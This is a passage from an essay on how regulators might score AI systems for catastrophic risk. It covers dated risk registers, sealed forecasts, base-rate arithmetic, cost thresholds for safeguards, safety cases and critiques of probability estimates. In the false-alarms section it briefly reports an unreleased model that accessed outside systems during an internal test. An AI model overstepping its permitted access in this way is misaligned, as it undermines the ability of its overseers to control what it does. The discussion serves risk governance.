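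Every entry needs two dates, one for when something happened and one for when the register's keepers learned of it. Corrections should add a new entry and leave the old one in place. The register would list Astra as "Critical not ruled out" from 7 August 2026 and "Critical" from 1 September, and anyone running a forward-in-time test could use only what was known on a given day. Jackson and colleagues also recommend listing the assumptions behind each estimate, so that a new type of attack or a much more capable model prompts a review of the estimates it affects.

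Testers already have plenty of guidance on what to record. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies of how to evaluate AI and report the results, although the studies differed on what counts as an evaluation.

Forecasters should seal their forecasts of the target. Each would write down a probability and the reasons for it, then give the file to a third party, which would publish the file's digital fingerprint. Any edit would change the fingerprint, so nobody could alter a forecast unnoticed after the event. Sealing also prevents forecasters from copying each other. If they also forecast events in the coming year, such as test results and break-ins, the third party could start checking their accuracy long before 2032.

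### An example record

This is how an invented record for model M might look on 1 June 2027:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version released on 1 March 2027, available only through the paid service | Observed |
| Capability in the test | 14 of 20 attack tasks completed on 4 March, with filters off | Observed |
| Capability with better tools | 15 to 19 tasks, according to three teams of testers | Estimated |
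| Exposure | 2.1 million active accounts in May | Observed |
| Users planning mass harm | 0 to 40, according to five analysts | Estimated |
| Safeguards in the test | Filter stopped 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests | Observed |
| Safeguards in use | Filter stops 80% to 97% of real dangerous requests | Estimated |
| Harm so far | Two reported break-ins, no deaths, $3 million in damage | Observed |
| Chance of a catastrophe before 1 March 2032 | Eight sealed forecasts, from 0.01% to 4% | Estimated |
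| Whether that catastrophe happens | Blank | Unknowable before the deadline, unless it happens sooner |
| What would have happened without the safeguards | Blank | Unknowable |
| The true probability of a catastrophe | Blank | Unknowable |

An observed entry can still be incomplete. The two break-ins are only those that a victim noticed and an investigator traced to M, so there may be others. The filter's test result covers only the 1,000 requests that testers wrote, so its performance against real attackers has a separate row.

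The true probability will remain unknown after the deadline. If nothing happens, the forecaster who said 0.01% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99%, and the one who said 4% will have given it 96%. The ratio between them is 1.04, so five years without a catastrophe would favour the lower forecast only slightly. If a catastrophe did happen, the ratio would be 400 to 1 in favour of the higher forecast.

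### What is feasible now

A regulator with enough legal authority could start most of this data set today. It would take little effort to write the target, date the entries, keep individual ratings and seal forecasts. A complete register is harder to build because developers hold the figures on users and safeguards and may not want to share them. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body that collects safety reports from companies that hesitate to give them directly to regulators. They also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose risks in good faith, and different levels of access so that only trusted experts see dangerous details.

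With such a register, researchers could gather content, convergent and discriminant evidence for the capability labels, and predictive evidence for frequent harms such as fraud and break-ins. Before a catastrophe, no data set can contain positive examples of the target. Researchers also cannot use one to test whether a score ranks the systems that cause catastrophes above the others, or to show that its list of routes to catastrophe is complete. A data set also cannot show what systems that developers withheld would have done.

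Years without a catastrophe could provide some evidence, but slowly. By the rule of three, about 300 low-scoring models would each have to go five years without contributing to a catastrophe to support the claim that such models have less than a 1% chance of doing so in that time. If 60 of them entered the register each year from 2027, the last five-year record would be complete at the end of 2036. Even then, the calculation would hold only if the 300 models' risks were independent, which is unlikely for the reasons given earlier.

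## Which decisions can such a score support?

A regulator can't wait until the end of 2036 to decide which AI systems to inspect or restrict, but some decisions need much less evidence than others. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a lower bound or a rough direction may be enough to decide which safeguard to improve first, while enforcing a limit on risk may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound.

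### Four uses of a score

| Use | Consequence of an error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting incident reports for human review | Staff read a serious report late | Agreement with careful reviewers on reports the classifier hasn't seen |
| Ranking systems for further testing | Testers spend a month on the wrong model | A record of predicting later test results |
| Triggering safeguards | A useful product comes out late, or a dangerous one comes out unprotected | A defensible range for the probability of catastrophe, and the safeguard's cost and effect |
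| Certifying a system as safe | People rely on a system that can cause a catastrophe | An upper limit on the risk that covers every important route |

Sorting reports for staff to review needs the least evidence, because the classifier only has to predict which ones they would consider serious. If 1,000 reports arrive each month, 20 of them are serious and staff have time to read 100, reading at random finds two serious reports on average. A classifier that puts 14 of the 20 in its top 100 lets the same staff find seven times as many. They can look for serious reports it missed by also reading a random sample of the rest.

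Using the score to rank systems for testing is also fairly undemanding, because only the order matters. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still agree on which countermeasure is best. The other two uses depend on how common dangerous systems are.

### What 95% accuracy means for a rare danger

Sensitivity, the same measure as coverage in EPSS, is the share of dangerous systems that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. Suppose both are 95%, and one system in 1,000 would contribute to a catastrophe if released. For 100,000 systems, the results would be:

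| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged systems, or 1.9%, are dangerous. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag leads to a $20,000 review, the regulator spends about $100 million and finds 95 dangerous systems. If each flag leads to a ban, the regulator bans 4,995 harmless systems along with the 95 dangerous ones.

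A certificate based on the share of unflagged systems that are dangerous would mostly reflect the low base rate. Only about one in 19,000 unflagged systems is dangerous, but if a program flagged 5% of systems at random, 99.9% of those it passed would still be harmless.

The calculation also assumes a sensitivity that nobody can measure, because there are no catastrophes to test the classifier on. Designers can at least estimate specificity from systems that have caused no catastrophe, although some of those may cause one later. With specificity still at 95%, the chance that a flagged system is dangerous could be any of these:

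| Sensitivity | Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

In the bottom row, the classifier flags dangerous and harmless systems equally often, so a flag carries no information.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a system will cause a catastrophe without a certain safeguard, *e* the fraction of that probability the safeguard removes, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the safeguard. The expected saving is *p* × *e* × *L*, so a regulator who wants to minimise expected cost should act when

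*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

For a safeguard that costs $1 billion and is 50% effective against a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is

$1 billion / (0.5 × $1 trillion) = 0.2%

The flagged systems in the first example, at 1.9%, are well above this threshold, so the safeguard would be worth its cost even though 98% of the flags are false alarms. But if the classifier's true sensitivity were below about 10%, the chance for a flagged system would fall below 0.2%, and a flag would no longer justify the cost.

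Estimates between 0.1% and 1% are close together by the standards of this field, yet they can support opposite decisions:

| Estimated probability | Expected saving | Safeguard costs $50 million | Safeguard costs $1 billion | Safeguard costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| 1% | $5 billion | Act | Act | Don't act |

The disagreement affects the decision only in the $1 billion column. The cheap safeguard is worth having under either estimate and the expensive one under neither, so the regulator can decide on those two without knowing which estimate is right.

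A regulator who considers 0.1% and 1% equally likely should use their average, 0.55%, and buy the $1 billion safeguard. But there is a 50% chance that the true figure is 0.1%, in which case the safeguard costs $500 million more than it saves. The regulator could therefore justify paying up to $250 million for a test that revealed the true figure before the decision. So scores can be useful for choosing what to test, even when the scores are too uncertain to decide anything else.

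To value a safeguard, a regulator needs to know the average loss from a catastrophe as well as its probability. California's definition of catastrophe starts at $1 billion in property damage. A 50% effective safeguard against a loss of exactly that size saves at most $500 million, even if the catastrophe is certain. A classifier that estimates only the chance of crossing that threshold leaves out the average loss above it.

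### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, but extinction by AI has no suitable reference class. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a theory. This partly works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global disaster. No comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. Forecasters are therefore left with personal judgment, and their judgments vary widely. In the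 2022 forecasting tournament discussed earlier, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G never reports less than 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G on one common scoring rule, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

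These figures are high partly because F and G forecast different events, most of them fairly common. If both forecast the same rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly 1,000 events would be enough. Forecasters' habits with small probabilities are therefore easier to test than the thought experiment suggests. But as with the test questions in Cooke's method, skill at forecasting such events may not carry over to AI catastrophes.

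Their other main concern is legitimacy. A government that bans companies from releasing their models for download burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the rule. It owes them an explanation, and a median expert forecast of 3% isn't one. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against treating extinction as an almost unlimited loss. In the formula above, the threshold approaches zero as *L* grows, so even a tiny, baseless probability could justify any restriction.

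The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. A regulator who accepts the other figures in the example and minimises expected cost, but declines the $1 billion safeguard, is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%. Leaving the number unstated doesn't avoid that judgment and makes it harder for others to challenge. This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and the decision implies only that the regulator puts the risk on one side of a threshold. A regulator may also decline for reasons outside the formula, such as a lack of legal authority.

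Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better security for hospital computers is a plausible example, because it also stops ordinary criminals. One reader commented on the essay that policies should also help if the risk is high, and that people who distrust the forecasts can't be confident that restricting AI development is wrong. The objection is fair, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor claim that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

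Their argument is most convincing against using a single number to justify an expensive restriction. It is much weaker against comparing a wide range with a threshold, as in the table above, because that comparison can show that the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. They also don't object to forecasting milestones such as benchmark results, which a classifier could predict and researchers could check.

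### Lessons from scoring people

Courts, hospitals and employers already use predictive scores to make decisions about people. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined eight such programs, including ones that predict which defendants will be arrested again and which students will drop out. They consider this use of machine learning illegitimate unless the people responsible can justify it, and raise seven objections. Their definition of predictive optimization covers only decisions about individuals, so it excludes scores for AI systems, but most of the objections still apply.

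A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be very likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring won't keep her enrolled. Similarly, a model may have a high score because anyone can download it, and a filter that users can remove will do little to reduce its risk. The classifier estimates the risk, *p*, but the regulator also needs *e*, the effect of the safeguard. Wang and colleagues contrast such cases with deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

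They also object that the training data may not match the cases a program will score, that its labels may not measure what people care about, and that people will game the program. All three problems affect AI classifiers too. One tool for pre-trial decisions drew on 1.5 million cases, but in some places that used it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the training data. The tool's cutoffs were wrong there, so courts detained too many people.

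Many social outcomes also can't be predicted accurately. The healthcare software company Epic claimed that its program for predicting sepsis would rank a patient who developed the condition above one who didn't at least 76% of the time. Hundreds of hospitals used it before an independent study found that the figure was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers could check Epic's claim because many patients had developed sepsis.

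The objection about fairness applies least well to AI models. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated score can't guarantee that harmless members of each group face the same chance of a false alarm. This is unjust to individual defendants. An AI model has no claim to equal treatment, but a small company may have good reason to complain if its harmless open model faces more false alarms than its competitors' closed ones.

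AI developers can also contest a score more easily than most people can, because a company can add a safeguard and ask for a new test within a week, while a defendant can't repeat the last two years to show that he wouldn't reoffend. But the regulator then has to explain the score and hear appeals, which uses up some of the time an automatic score was supposed to save.

Wang and colleagues expect more justification when a decision has severe consequences, imposes a burden and leaves the affected person with no alternative. A nationwide ban on releasing a model meets all three conditions, so the regulator should have to show that the score is good enough, rather than leaving the developer to prove that it isn't.

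One suggested alternative for allocating scarce places, such as those at colleges, is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A regulator that can test ten models a year could adapt this by testing the seven with the highest scores and three chosen at random from the rest. If, over several years, testers found dangerous capabilities in as large a share of the randomly chosen models as of the top-scoring ones, the ranking would be useless for choosing which models to test.

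### Deciding without a catastrophe score

Capability triggers, safety cases and precautionary rules can all guide decisions without a probability of catastrophe.

A capability trigger requires safeguards when a model gets a certain test result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces company policies of this kind to 2023 and counts twelve of them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for a national law based on the same principle. The weakness of such triggers, as with the risk tiers discussed earlier, is that a capability is only one part of the risk.

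Because tests can underestimate a model's abilities, Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that is larger where measurement is less certain and the possible harm is greater. For example, suppose that any model able to complete 16 of 20 attack tasks needs safeguards, and that better tools can raise a test result by as many as five tasks. The trigger for safeguards should then be a test result of 11 tasks. Model M completed 14 in its test, so it would need them.

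Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They originated in safety-critical industries. The developer of model M might argue that its paid service is acceptably safe for the next six months because:

- M gives novices little help with the hardest steps in making a weapon, according to an uplift trial;
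- filters block most requests for the help it could give;
- staff detect and close suspicious accounts before a user can finish a project.

A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, for example by objecting that the uplift trial may have used an older version of M, or that a patient attacker may have spread his requests over fifty accounts. The reviewer can reject the case without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because the developer has to make the argument. But a safety case can be persuasive about three routes to disaster and leave out a fourth. Jackson and colleagues note that safety cases aren't designed to cover every risk or to produce probabilities, and they recommend using risk models as part of the evidence.

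A precautionary rule applies safeguards to a whole class of systems until someone shows that a member doesn't need them. In December 2025, OpenAI was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). Such a rule can't miss a dangerous model in the class, and developers gain nothing by hiding test results that might show that a model needs the safeguards. The rule is reasonable when the safeguards are cheap. Applying a $50 million safeguard to 100 models would cost $5 billion, but a $1 billion safeguard would cost $100 billion, and most of that might go to harmless models.

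### False alarms and false reassurance

When a regulator restricts a harmless system, patients may wait longer for a treatment the system would have helped discover, and security teams may lose a tool for finding flaws before criminals do. Caputo and colleagues think risk management should count these lost benefits, but acknowledge that they are even harder to measure than the risks. Frequent false alarms can also make real ones less effective, because staff who have looked into fifty flagged systems and found nothing may check the next one less carefully.

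False reassurance can lead to the catastrophe itself, and it may also make people less careful. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that gives driving licences to teenagers whom a program rates as low-risk. The teenagers conclude that they are safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels out the early gains in safety. Similarly, a power company might stop monitoring an AI agent once a regulator has certified it.

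The 0.2% threshold gives equal weight to a dollar lost through either error. Among 500 systems that each have a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, we should expect one catastrophe. Safeguarding all of them costs $500 billion and, if the safeguards are 50% effective, prevents an expected $500 billion in losses. At this threshold, paying for 499 unnecessary safeguards is acceptable in order to provide the one that is needed. A society may choose a lower threshold if it cares more about avoiding mass deaths than about saving money, or a higher one if it fears losing medical advances.

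It may never be clear which error a regulator or company has made. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of a certain kind while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test. The pause wasted time and expensive computing capacity if the run would have been harmless, but otherwise it may have prevented another break-in.

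### Reporting a score, and when to withhold it

A score of "7 out of 10" or "high risk" lets readers supply their own meaning. A better report names the system and the outcome, gives a range, and shows how well earlier predictions of the same kind turned out. For model M, it might read:

> This assessment covers the version released on 1 March 2027, in the paid service only. The classifier predicts that the system will complete 12 to 16 of the 20 tasks in June's hacking test. In forward-in-time tests, 87 of 100 such ranges contained the result. The system ranks 3rd of 60 in priority for further testing. The classifier gives no score for the probability of a catastrophe before 1 March 2032 because its training data contain no catastrophes. Eight experts' forecasts of that probability, which the classifier did not use, range from 0.01% to 4%. This assessment is valid until 1 September 2027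 or the next update.

The "no score" entry means that the classifier abstains. It should always abstain on the catastrophe target, and it should abstain on unfamiliar systems even for targets it can predict, such as test results. The designers might require at least five similar systems in the training data before the classifier returns a score. A classifier trained on agents that handle five-hour tasks would then return no score for an agent that handles twelve-hour tasks.

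Abstaining can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose it is right about 76 of 80 familiar systems and 8 of 20 unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy is 84% if it scores all 100 and 95% if it abstains on the unfamiliar 20, although its predictions for the other 80 are the same. The designers should therefore publish the share of systems it abstains on and a list of them, which is likely to include the newest and most capable models.

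The regulator also has to decide in advance what happens when the classifier abstains. Unscored systems should go to human testers, because if they went straight to market, a developer could avoid scrutiny by making its model unusual. The expiry date is still necessary, because a familiar model can become more dangerous when criminals find a new use for it, and nothing in its features would cause the classifier to abstain.

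To inform a decision about safeguards, the report should also give the threshold probability above which each safeguard pays for itself. For a safeguard that costs $40 million and is 50% effective against a $1 trillion loss, the threshold is 0.008%. All eight forecasts for model M are above that, so the regulator can require the safeguard without deciding which expert is right. If the safeguard cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.2%, which is between the lowest and highest forecasts, and the regulator would have to explain which forecasts it relied on and why.
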